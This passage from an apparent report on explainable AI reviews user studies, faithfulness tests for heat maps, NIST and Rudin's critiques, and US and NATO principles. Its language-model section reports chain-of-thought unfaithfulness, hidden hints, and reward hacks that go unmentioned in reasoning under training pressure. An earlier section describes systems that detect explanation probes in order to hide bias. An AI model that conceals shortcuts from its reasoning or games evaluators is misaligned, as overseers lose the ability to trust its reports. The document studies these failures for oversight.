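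Alufaisan and colleagues note that they could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. On the income task, people with explanations clearly outperformed people with no AI. Without the middle group, which saw the AI's answers but no explanations, they might have credited the explanations with a benefit that came from the answers. The Naval Research Laboratory's template for the XAI program guarded against this mistake by including a condition without explanations. The radiologist study had no such condition.

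One experiment can miss a small effect, so pooled results are stronger evidence. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis from the University of Bamberg, combined 33 studies. It compared people who had an AI and its explanations with people who had no help (4,589 participants) and with people who had only the AI's answers (7,706 participants). Haag measured each effect as the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread between individuals.

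| People with an AI and explanations, compared with people who had | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| The AI's answers alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The AI's answers alone, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The AI's answers alone, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation was about 11 percentage points. With that spread, an effect of 0.52 means nearly six more correct decisions in a hundred, and an effect of 0.09 means one more. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's answers. Even the one extra decision is doubtful, because the effect was larger in studies with weaker methods, such as those that did not explain how they assigned people to groups. In the most careful studies, the effect was too small to distinguish from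 zero.

The form of the explanation made little difference. Marking the important features had an effect of 0.11, showing examples had an effect of 0.07, and describing what would have changed the answer had an effect of −0.02. These differences were not significant. But results varied between studies, and Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task.

Haag's result has limits that matter for defense. He included only tasks in which each decision is right or wrong, and left out studies that asked people to predict the AI or gave them explanations only after they had decided. The analysis therefore does not cover using explanations to find faults, where Oregon State had its success, or to learn, as in Shymanski and colleagues' pension experiment. Haag also could not test whether valid explanations help more than invalid ones, because most of the studies had not measured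 validity or did not differ enough for a comparison. A small average effect could combine benefits from valid explanations with harm from invalid ones.

This evidence only partly supports DARPA's takeaway about difficulty. If an analyst already gets 98 of 100 photographs right, an explanation can add at most two. But a difficult task doesn't guarantee that explanations will help. Participants in the study by Alufaisan and colleagues were right only 66% of the time, so they had plenty of room to improve, but explanations did not measurably help them.

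The takeaway that explanations help most when the AI is wrong is plausible, since a user who follows a correct answer needs no help. In the Rutgers team's earlier work with ordinary photographs, heat maps helped people detect the classifier's errors, while examples helped them recognize when it was right. Alufaisan and colleagues found no such benefit. Their participants followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but explanations made no difference to how often they did.

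Explanations can help users catch an AI's errors without improving their overall accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and explanations lead a user to catch five of its ten errors instead of two. That adds three correct decisions, but the total doesn't change if the explanations also make the user doubt and reject three more of the 90 right answers. An analyst whose misses do far more harm than false alarms might still want the explanations, so an average score is a poor guide for that job.

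Explanations can also hurt performance, as DARPA's takeaway about mental effort implies. Alufaisan and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations overloaded people with information and made them less able to spot the AI's mistakes. They also cite research in which people's preferences and trust did not predict their performance. DARPA's finding that users prefer systems with explanations is therefore useful to someone who wants people to adopt a system, but it is little evidence of whether they will use it well.

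### Crowd workers in place of soldiers and analysts

The participants in these experiments were students, gamers, junior doctors and online workers, not intelligence analysts or drone operators. Khanna and colleagues note that researchers sometimes use strategy games as a proxy for dangerous situations such as military operations, but misjudging an agent has less serious consequences in a game like StarCraft II.

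Crowd workers and analysts differ as much in their working conditions as in their stakes. Alufaisan and colleagues paid $4 for 60 judgments, including ten for practice, and the median participant finished in 18 minutes. That left about 18 seconds per judgment to read about a person, consider the AI's answer and its explanation, and decide. An analyst might use the same tool for months and have to defend a decision to a superior. Someone in a hurry may skip an explanation that a professional would study, so crowd experiments could underestimate how much explanations can help.

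Unsupervised studies also lose data. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes a Mechanical Turk experiment that kept 115 of its 147 participants. Excluding more than a fifth of a sample can be justified, but it gives researchers some freedom over the result. Haag counted exclusions of more than 10% as one possible sign of bias.

The case for using crowd workers is that small effects need large samples. By the standard formula, an experiment needs about 1,900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.09. All of the program's supervised participants together would fill one such group. An effect size of 0.5 needs only about 63 people per group, which a military trial could recruit. An effect that large is also closer to what would justify training people to use a new tool.

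Professionals and online workers probably share some habits of mind. The Rutgers researchers had found that ordinary people tend to expect an AI to see what they see. Likewise, when the classifier reported a collapsed lung, the junior doctors' own diagnoses influenced their predictions, even with the explanation in front of them.

Expertise could change the results in either direction. Some of the doctors refused to certify the classifier because it relied on the wrong part of the lung, which an online worker would have no way of knowing. But expertise can also make a false explanation more convincing. A heat map that highlights a tank's gun barrel might mean little to a worker who knows nothing about tanks, but a military analyst would expect the classifier to use the barrel. If it actually used something else, the heat map could be most persuasive to DARPA's intended users.

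## How to test whether an explanation is faithful

An engineer can test whether the tank classifier relied on the gun barrel by hiding the barrel and running the classifier again. If the score for "tank" barely changes, the barrel made little difference to that label, however sensible the heat map looked. Most direct tests of faithfulness similarly change the image or the model and check whether the explanation still fits. They don't ask users, because an analyst's opinion of a heat map cannot show what the classifier relied on.

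### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two such tests in the paper that presented RISE, their random masking method. For the deletion score, a program ranks the pixels of an image by the importance that a heat map gives them. It blackens the top-ranked pixels, runs the classifier and records the classifier's score for the label, then repeats this with the next batch until the whole image is black. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the classifier's score against the share of pixels removed. If the heat map gives the highest importance to the pixels the classifier relies on, the curve drops early and the area is small, so a lower deletion score is better.

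Suppose an engineer tests two maps for the photograph of the tank in the snow. The pleasing map ranks the gun barrel and the rest of the tank highest, while the faithful map ranks the snow highest. The scores are invented:

| Pixels removed | Score for "tank", pleasing map | Score for "tank", faithful map |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
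| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Area under the curve | 0.63 | 0.26 |

The area is the width of each step times the average of the scores at its two ends, added up over the four steps. For the pleasing map, this gives:

$$0.25\left(\frac{0.90}{2} + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.40 + \frac{0.05}{2}\right) \approx 0.63$$

After the program blackens half of the photograph in the pleasing map's order, the tank is gone, but the classifier still gives "tank" a score of 0.80 because much of the snow remains. Blackening only a quarter of the pixels in the faithful map's order lowers the score to 0.30.

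The insertion score works in the other direction. The program starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in order of importance. A good map makes the classifier's score rise early, so a larger area under the score curve is better.

On a standard collection of photographs, with the network ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion. LIME, which approximates the model with a weighted sum, scored 0.122 and 0.694. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals, scored 0.123 and 0.677. The deletion test somewhat favored RISE, because RISE makes its maps by darkening pixels and the test blackens them.

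Petsiuk and colleagues also ran a "pointing game", which counts how often a map's most important pixel falls inside a box people drew around the object. The misleading map of the gun barrel would score higher on this test than the faithful map of the snow.

### When removal creates unnatural images

When parts of a photograph are blacked out, the classifier's score may drop because the image is unlike anything in its training data, not because important evidence is gone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a fixed color, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on normal images to 0.5% on the altered ones. But new networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information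 had survived, so the original network failed mainly because such images were unfamiliar to it.

Altered images can also contain false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that an oval patch restored on a plain background may be classified as a balloon, so they started the insertion test from a blurred image instead. They did not use blurring for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

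Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every image in the training and test sets, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. They first tried it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which mattered, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked features, which made the worst possible ranking look informative, but with retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and only the four that mattered were left.

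They then applied ROAR to real images. Three popular ways of making heat maps did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Only two methods clearly beat it, and both combine many maps made from noisy copies of an image. The test takes a lot of computation, since it required 540 modified datasets and five training runs for each condition.

ROAR also tests a retrained network instead of the one the map explained, a problem that more computing power cannot solve. Suppose a faithful map leads ROAR to remove all the snow from the tank photographs. A new network could learn to recognize gun barrels instead and be just as accurate. The map would then fail the test, although it was right about the original classifier. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the model changes and that duplicate evidence can hide a feature's importance. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found a persistent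 bias connected with how blurry the maps are. The same bias affects ROAD, a test meant to keep altered images closer to natural ones.

The choice of replacement pixels matters even without retraining. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) calculated deletion scores for more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 images, replacing pixels with black, noise, local averages and other fillers. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the filler.

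They proved that this can happen even in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For example, a bright pixel might have a brightness of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and a dim one a brightness of 0.1 and a weight of 3. Blackening the bright pixel lowers the score by 0.9, compared with 0.3 for the dim one, so the best map ranks the bright pixel first. But adding noise to the dim pixel changes the score three times as much as adding the same noise to the bright one. When the filler is black, RISE is one of the methods that achieve the best possible deletion score for a linear model. When noise is added instead, RISE no longer achieves the best score, but methods based on the gradient do. The gradient measures how much the score responds to a small change in each pixel.

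Insertion gave more stable rankings, but this was because about 80% of its score came from highly unnatural images, so a map could score well by making the image look normal again as quickly as possible. Picard and colleagues found that existing fillers either left information behind or produced unnatural images. They generated a filler image for each model, designed to produce no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

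A contractor could report results only for the filler that favors its own method. A buyer can prevent this by choosing one or more fillers before the contractor runs the test.

### Randomizing the model

Another test changes the model instead of the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, with random ones. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back to the first, comparing the heat maps at each stage. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a lot.

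Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomized the network's layers, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed no matter how many layers they randomized. A user could therefore have seen a neat outline of a bird from a network that could no longer recognize birds. For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the map was displayed. The random weights scrambled which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it, but a map that showed only the size of each pixel's effect still looked like the bird.

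In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned what a zero looks like.

The researchers compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Some of the maps looked very similar to that output. This suggests one way the misleading map of the tank could arise. A gun barrel has long, sharp edges and a snowfield has few, so a method that mostly traces edges would highlight the barrel regardless of what the classifier relied on.

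Passing the randomization test does not prove that a map is faithful. A program that turned the network's weights into a random pattern would pass, since new weights would produce a new pattern. Failing is more informative, but it may depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object, and trained one network to identify a digit and another to identify a shape. Guided backpropagation passed in this setup, because it highlighted the object that determined the label and its maps looked different for an untrained network. The paper still accepts that a map cannot explain a model it does not depend on.

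When researchers train a network to rely on a known object, they know the right answer in advance, as the Charles River team did when it planted faults in its game-playing agents. But they know it only for the model they built for the test, so an explanation method that works there may still fail on the model an analyst uses.

### Tests that disagree

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) found that researchers calculated the same kinds of faithfulness score in different ways, that these differences significantly affected the results, and that the resulting rankings of explanation methods could be untrustworthy. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, found that results also depend on how large an area the test removes at a time and on whether it tracks the model's score for the predicted label or for the correct one.

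Even if the calculations were standardized, reasonable tests could still disagree because they can measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Sufficiency measures how much the score drops when only the highlighted part remains, and a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when only that part is removed, and a large drop is good.

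Suppose a whole photograph scores 0.9 for "tank". One explanation highlights a snowy field and another highlights some snowy trees:

| | Snowy field | Snowy trees |
|---|---|---|
| Score with only this area visible | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Score with only this area hidden | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The field is the better explanation by sufficiency, which measures whether the evidence shown is enough to produce the output, and the trees are the better explanation by comprehensiveness, which measures whether the output depends on the evidence shown. Both measures are correct. The general definition of faithfulness does not specify which kind of evidence an explanation is meant to show.

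Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone choosing a measure must justify it by the setting in which people will use the explanation. Their example is the notice that a US lender must send to rejected loan applicants, listing the principal reasons. They found that this legal setting justified some of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and left others open. In intelligence work, the choice of measure would similarly depend on the analyst's task. An analyst who wants to know what could make the classifier miss a tank needs comprehensiveness, which measures what happens when evidence is removed. Sufficiency is more useful to an analyst who must include a cropped image in a report as the basis for an alert.

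### The assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg traced the disagreements to three assumptions about what a model's reasoning is. Deletion scores and similar tests usually assume that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The independence assumption fails when any one of several snowy patches is enough to produce the label, because hiding them one at a time makes each look irrelevant.

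Researchers who judge a simple copy by how often it agrees with the original assume that two models with the same outputs reason in the same way. This is unsafe because a decision tree can check for gun barrels while the deep network it copies responds to snow. Others assume that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions about similar inputs, so slightly brightening a photograph should not change the explanation much. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. One bad example is enough to disprove faithfulness, but proving it would require checking an enormous number of images.

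They also warned against testing explanations only on outputs that people know to be correct, because a faithful method has to explain the model's mistakes as well. They warned against comparing explanations with answers that people have marked as right, because those answers reflect what the model should have done, not necessarily what it did.

If no explanation is perfectly faithful, finding another failure of a popular method does little to help users judge when they can rely on it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggested measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs. An evaluator might find that a heat map is reliable for winter photographs of vehicles from one type of camera and make no claim about other photographs. An analyst could use that result if somebody checks which photographs it covers.

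### NIST's explanation accuracy

In September 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, made faithfulness a separate principle. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) proposed that an explainable system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that its intended users should understand them, that the explanation should be accurate, and that the system should operate only within its design limits and when its confidence is high enough. They defined an accurate explanation as one that gives the true reason for the output "and/or" correctly describes the system's process.

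Phillips and colleagues say that a system could give explanations its users understand and still not meet the standard of explanation accuracy. They separate this standard from decision accuracy, since a system can give a false reason for a right decision or the true reason for a wrong one. This avoids the main gap in DARPA's list of measures. NIST's review of evaluation methods puts the IHMC team's satisfaction scale under "meaningful", its term for whether users understand an explanation, and puts deletion tests, ROAR and weight randomization under explanation accuracy.

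The principle sets no minimum accuracy for explanations. Phillips and colleagues wrote that researchers were still developing ways to measure accuracy, and they deliberately allowed explanations to vary in detail. A short explanation for a layperson can omit much of what an expert needs. The phrase "and/or" in the definition loosens the requirement further. NIST counts documentation and information about training data as part of a system's process, so an accurate account of how a developer built the system might qualify without giving the reason for any particular output.

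NIST's report also describes ways to cheat. Tools such as LIME explain a model by feeding it many slightly altered inputs, which often look different from real data. A dishonest developer can build a system that recognizes these inputs and gives harmless answers to them, while making biased decisions about real cases. The explanation is then accurate for the altered inputs but false for real people. The same trick could fool an evaluator who uses a deletion test, because that test also relies on unnatural images.

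People do not reliably explain their own decisions accurately either. Phillips and colleagues cite experiments in which participants gave reasons for choices they had never made, and others in which people were wrong about which facial features they used to recognize someone. A buyer who only required an AI system to explain itself as accurately as a human expert does would therefore be setting a low standard.

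### Rudin's case against post hoc explanations

Rudin argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere, and a user who cannot tell where cannot fully trust the explanation or, by extension, the model.

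Rudin thinks this has already misled people. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model that approximated the scores of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She would rather call such approximations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

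Rudin also objects that an accurate explanation can still leave out too much. In one of her examples, a heat map shows which parts of a photograph of a dog support the label "Siberian husky", and another shows which parts support "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. Either one might correctly show where the network found its evidence, but neither explains how a dog's face could be evidence of a flute. Rudin adds that if the model fails, engineers have to troubleshoot both the model and its explanation.

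The logical part of Rudin's argument proves less than it seems to, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. "The snow raised the score" omits nearly everything the tank classifier computed, but it is true, and it is what the analyst most needs to know. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes critics who go further than Rudin and hold that any match between a post hoc explanation and a model's reasoning is a matter of chance. That view is hard to reconcile with RISE, which calculates its maps from the classifier's own scores.

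*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) gives evidence against Rudin's recommendation to use interpretable models. The paper turns explanations into predictors and measures how well they perform the original task using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The opaque model scored 0.917, an interpretable model scored 0.900, and a predictor built from the opaque model's explanations, made with the popular method SHAP, scored 0.895. The paper concludes that users can keep the opaque model's accuracy and lose little of what the interpretable model would have shown them.

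But a predictor built from false explanations could also score well, as the paper acknowledges. A rule that looks for gun barrels predicts tanks accurately in winter photographs even though the classifier relies on snow. The study therefore measures how much an explanation reveals about the task rather than about the model. Users would also lose only 0.017 in accuracy with the interpretable model. For a decision about someone's liberty, it would be reasonable to accept that loss in return for a model whose rules a judge can read.

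With drone video, by contrast, a developer may have no interpretable model that works well enough, and in practice would then have to either test the explanations or not use the system.

### Language models that explain themselves in words

Large language models can produce an explanation without a heat map or a second network. Many write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks more promising than a justification written afterward because the model can use the text when it generates the answer. But the model might not use the text, and the text may leave out whatever determined the answer.

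One test is to alter a model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after researchers add a serious mistake to its reasoning, the answer probably did not depend on that step. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that language models could reach the correct answer despite such changes.

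Researchers can also add a hint to a question. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors answer C. If the model switches to C, and keeps doing so when they repeat the test, the hint caused the switch. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. If it supports C with facts about chemistry but leaves out the professor, the explanation is unfaithful, even if the chemistry is correct. As with deletion, the researchers change one thing and already know what the explanation should include.

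In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that language models sometimes rationalize answers that came from superficial cues in the question. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested whether newer models, trained to reason at length, disclose the hints they use, and found that they don't always do so. *Lie to Me* cites a more encouraging study by other researchers, which found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without such training. However, that study used only one set of questions and only hints that invite a model to agree with the user.

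Planted hints are artificial, so they may not show whether models give unfaithful explanations in normal use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such explanations in ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that contradict each other. For example, it might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter. If it argues well for both answers, something other than those arguments is probably producing the yes. Models trained to reason did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

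*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* also cites Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent and do not examine its internal workings. The objection matters more when a model passes than when it fails. If a hint changed the answer and the explanation didn't mention it, the explanation omitted a cause, whatever happened inside the network. But a model whose explanations mention every planted hint might still omit other influences that nobody tested.

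Omissions may be worse than errors of detail for someone who supervises an AI system. *Lie to Me* describes research that separates faithfulness from "monitorability" and finds that a model can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because its reasoning leaves out key factors. For example, a drone's log could describe the wind, terrain and fuel correctly but omit that the drone had found a way to collect its reward without completing the mission.

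### What happened when training acted on written reasoning

Google published evidence in October 2026 that training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's safety work on the model, and a longer report gave the technical details. Google analyzed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. It looked at reward hacks, shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

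Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

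This was a small run, and Google did not use it in any released model. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. Google took this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the first run. At the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained useful evidence, but the lack of a mention had become much weaker evidence that it had not taken a shortcut.

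Rewarding a model for explanations that users like could carry the same risk. If users rate an accurate explanation that cites snow lower than one that cites gun barrels, training on those ratings rewards the model for citing gun barrels, which it can do while still relying on snow to find tanks.

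## What the US and NATO principles require

The Pentagon and NATO principles do not explicitly ban false explanations, which a model may give if it learns to give reasons that please people. The principles call for AI that is traceable, understandable and transparent, so whether a false explanation violates them depends on who has to understand the system and what they have to understand about it.

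### From the 2019 draft to the 2020 principle

The US wording began as a recommendation from a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, from October 2019, contains the draft text of five principles and the reasons for them. Secretary Mark Esper adopted a revised version on 21 February 2020, and the final text appears in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The traceability principle is a single sentence in both versions:

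| | Board's draft (2019) | Adopted principle (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| What it governs | The Pentagon's "AI engineering discipline" | The Pentagon's "AI capabilities" |
| Force | "should" | "will" |
| Who must understand | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" |
| How well | "an appropriate understanding" | The same |
| What they must understand | The technology, development processes and operational methods | The same |
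| What must be "transparent and auditable" | Methodologies, data sources, design procedure and documentation | The same |

The draft set a standard for a profession, so the Pentagon could arguably have met it by employing engineers who knew their field well, even if one project was done badly. The adopted version applies to how the department develops and deploys AI, which makes it easier to hold a particular project to the principle. The department gave no reason for the changes in its announcement.

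The last row of the table does not mention individual outputs. An auditor of the tank classifier could cite the principle to ask for the training photographs, the labeling instructions and the records of how engineers built the network. The auditor would have a weaker case for asking why the classifier labeled a particular photograph "tank". "Operational methods" could perhaps include how a system reaches each output, but the phrase more naturally refers to how the system works in general.

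### What the Board meant by "traceable"

The Board chose the word "traceable" to match the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which the United States had approved in May 2019. It began by reasoning that machine learning and networked systems were making military software more complex, and that the Pentagon needed the same modern software engineering tools as industry to keep up.

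The Board wanted the appropriate people in the department to receive the design documents during development and to know where the data came from. It recommended datasheets, which record how a dataset was collected, cleaned and labeled, what population it samples, when it should be retired and what it is unsuitable for. It also mentioned model cards, which are similar summaries for trained models.

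A datasheet could have helped the analyst with the tank classifier more than a heat map. If the datasheet had recorded that nearly all the tank photographs came from a winter exercise, an engineer could have suspected the snow problem before training began.

The Board suggested automatically probing deployed systems with hypothetical cases to look for bias, brittleness or drift from their training conditions. A few test photographs of desert tanks would have shown that the classifier missed them. The Board also proposed after-action reviews, but noted that these require stored data, which equipment at the front may have little room for. It also wanted logs of who used a system and for what purpose, so that people would not quietly reuse a model for an unintended purpose.

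All of these are records of how people built, tested and used a system. The probes come closest to explaining an output, but they record what the classifier did with each photograph, and people still have to infer why it did so.

The Board discussed explanations under a different principle, "reliable". It wrote that there "may be a need" for AI that can explain the logic behind a recommendation, and cited DARPA's program as evidence of the Pentagon's commitment. It called understanding that logic critical to trust, at least in the near term. The Board thought the level of explainability should depend on the mission. A system that puts no life, well-being or property at risk might need little or none, while one that could cause deaths would need more. But neither the Board's one-sentence "reliable" principle nor the version that Esper adopted mentions explanations.

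The Board also knew about the "black box" problem, included it in its recommendations for research, and expected work on reproducibility to help. But reproducing a result does not explain it. An engineer could run the tank classifier a thousand times on the same photograph and get the same label every time without learning that the classifier was relying on the snow.

### Who has to understand, and how much

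A system could have complied with the draft while misleading its users. If the engineers knew that the classifier relied on snow, then "technical experts" understood it, even if the analyst misunderstood it.

"Relevant personnel" can include the analyst. The Board's document supports this reading, because it states elsewhere that commanders, operators and legal advisers need an appropriate understanding of the technologies under their authority. But the change does not guarantee this broader duty, because the adopted principle does not define "relevant" or specify who decides. A project office could count the analyst, or only its engineers and managers.

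"Appropriate" is just as flexible, and in a related Pentagon policy that flexibility is deliberate. Since 2012 the department has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. The Board quotes US diplomats who defended the phrase in 2016, arguing that no single level suits every weapon because the right level depends on factors such as the weapon's function, the presence of civilians and the risk involved. The Board then applied similar reasoning to AI in general.

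On this approach, a mechanic whose software predicts when a truck's brakes will wear out might only need to know how often the software is right, but an analyst who recommends targets would need to know much more. The Board wrote that operators and commanders must learn how a system operates, how it is supposed to perform, and how to use it safely and effectively. The analyst who thinks the classifier relies on the gun barrel is wrong about how it operates. In winter, though, that analyst could still describe its expected performance correctly and use it safely, so a training course that tested only those two points would not expose the mistake.

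### The weapons directive

The Department of Defense has a more detailed policy for weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once activated, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

The directive repeats the 2020 principles and adds a design rule that developers must use appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the rule was new, connected it to the rise of deep learning, and noted that it closely follows the AI principles. The rule goes slightly further than the principles, since the traceability principle does not include the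 word "explainable".

The rule requires technology to be explainable *by* personnel, so the system does not have to explain itself. An engineer who can describe the network, its training and its data might be enough. Like the 2020 principle, the rule applies to technologies and data sources rather than to a weapon's choice of a particular target. The directive's glossary defines terms such as "failure" and "target selection", but not "transparent", "explainable" or "relevant personnel".

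The rules for operators are more concrete. The controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for instance by showing which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. They must also provide clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A screen could meet these requirements by showing that the weapon has selected a vehicle, will fire in ten seconds and will stop if the operator presses a button. It would not show why the system selected that vehicle, although the reason for a system's action is the first item on DARPA's list of users' questions.

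A weapon with pleasing but false explanations could therefore satisfy both the design rule and the rules for controls. Other parts of the directive would be harder for it to satisfy. The armed services must train operators and commanders to understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. An operator who wrongly believes that a weapon recognizes tanks by their gun barrels does not understand its limitations. Developers must also minimize failures that could lead to attacks on unintended targets, and the directive lists faulty human-machine interaction as a cause of failure.

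Under these provisions, a false explanation matters when it could lead someone to attack the wrong target. But an evaluator would normally check for attacks on the wrong target rather than for wrong reasons. If every scene on a test range had snow and a tank, the evaluator might find no such attacks even if the system's reasoning was wrong.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. Before the second approval, the officials must verify that the controls are understandable and that the use of AI will be consistent with the 2020 principles. They do not have to verify that any explanation is accurate. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the design rule on transparency.

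In 2023, the principles were not yet precise enough to test. The directive requires the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) and the under secretary for research and engineering to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for them. That work has since involved toolkits and review boards.

The directive does little for either of the users DARPA had in mind. It excludes unarmed platforms, such as PARC's simulated supply drones, and anything that is not a weapon system, which probably includes most software for intelligence analysts. Only the general principles apply to those systems.

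The directive was still in force in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law. The bill would also require weapons to keep records of "target selection data and logic", extending transparency to individual decisions. Congress was still considering the bill on 22 October 2026, when the Center for American Progress called for it to include robust guardrails in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

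The word "logic" doesn't fit neural networks well. A full log of the network's calculations would be accurate, but nobody could read it. If Congress passes this language, whoever applies it will have to decide whether a short, readable generated explanation counts as a record of the weapon's logic, even though it might be false.

### NATO's principle

NATO's 2021 principle is called "Explainability and Traceability", but its text is looser than that of the US principle. NATO committed itself and its members to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through "review methodologies, sources, and procedures". It did not specify who must be able to understand them, so it might be enough if an analyst, an engineer or an inspector can.

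The US principle also requires people to have an understanding, whereas NATO's requires applications to be understandable. An analyst with a false belief about the classifier arguably lacks the understanding the US principle requires. But a heat map of a gun barrel can be understandable even when it is wrong, so NATO's text is the easiest of these to satisfy with an explanation that merely pleases its users.

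A second sentence adds "verification, assessment and validation mechanisms", which NATO or a member state can provide. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation that it does what its users need. Either could catch a false explanation. If a specification required heat maps to identify what the classifier relied on, an evaluator would have to test them for faithfulness. If it required only that every alert come with a heat map, the misleading map would pass.

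NATO meant the principle as a baseline. It acknowledged that some members already had their own principles and left existing national and international obligations unchanged. It expected more detailed practices to follow and test centers to help develop them.

NATO revised its strategy in 2024, largely because of generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and sound. The revised version lists the six principles by name without rewording them. It distinguishes narrow AI, built for specific tasks, from large multi-purpose models, and calls the safety concerns about emerging AI significant. It also states that it is vital for NATO to use generative AI, where applicable, as soon as possible. It does not explain what "understandable" means for a model that can write a fluent justification of almost any answer.

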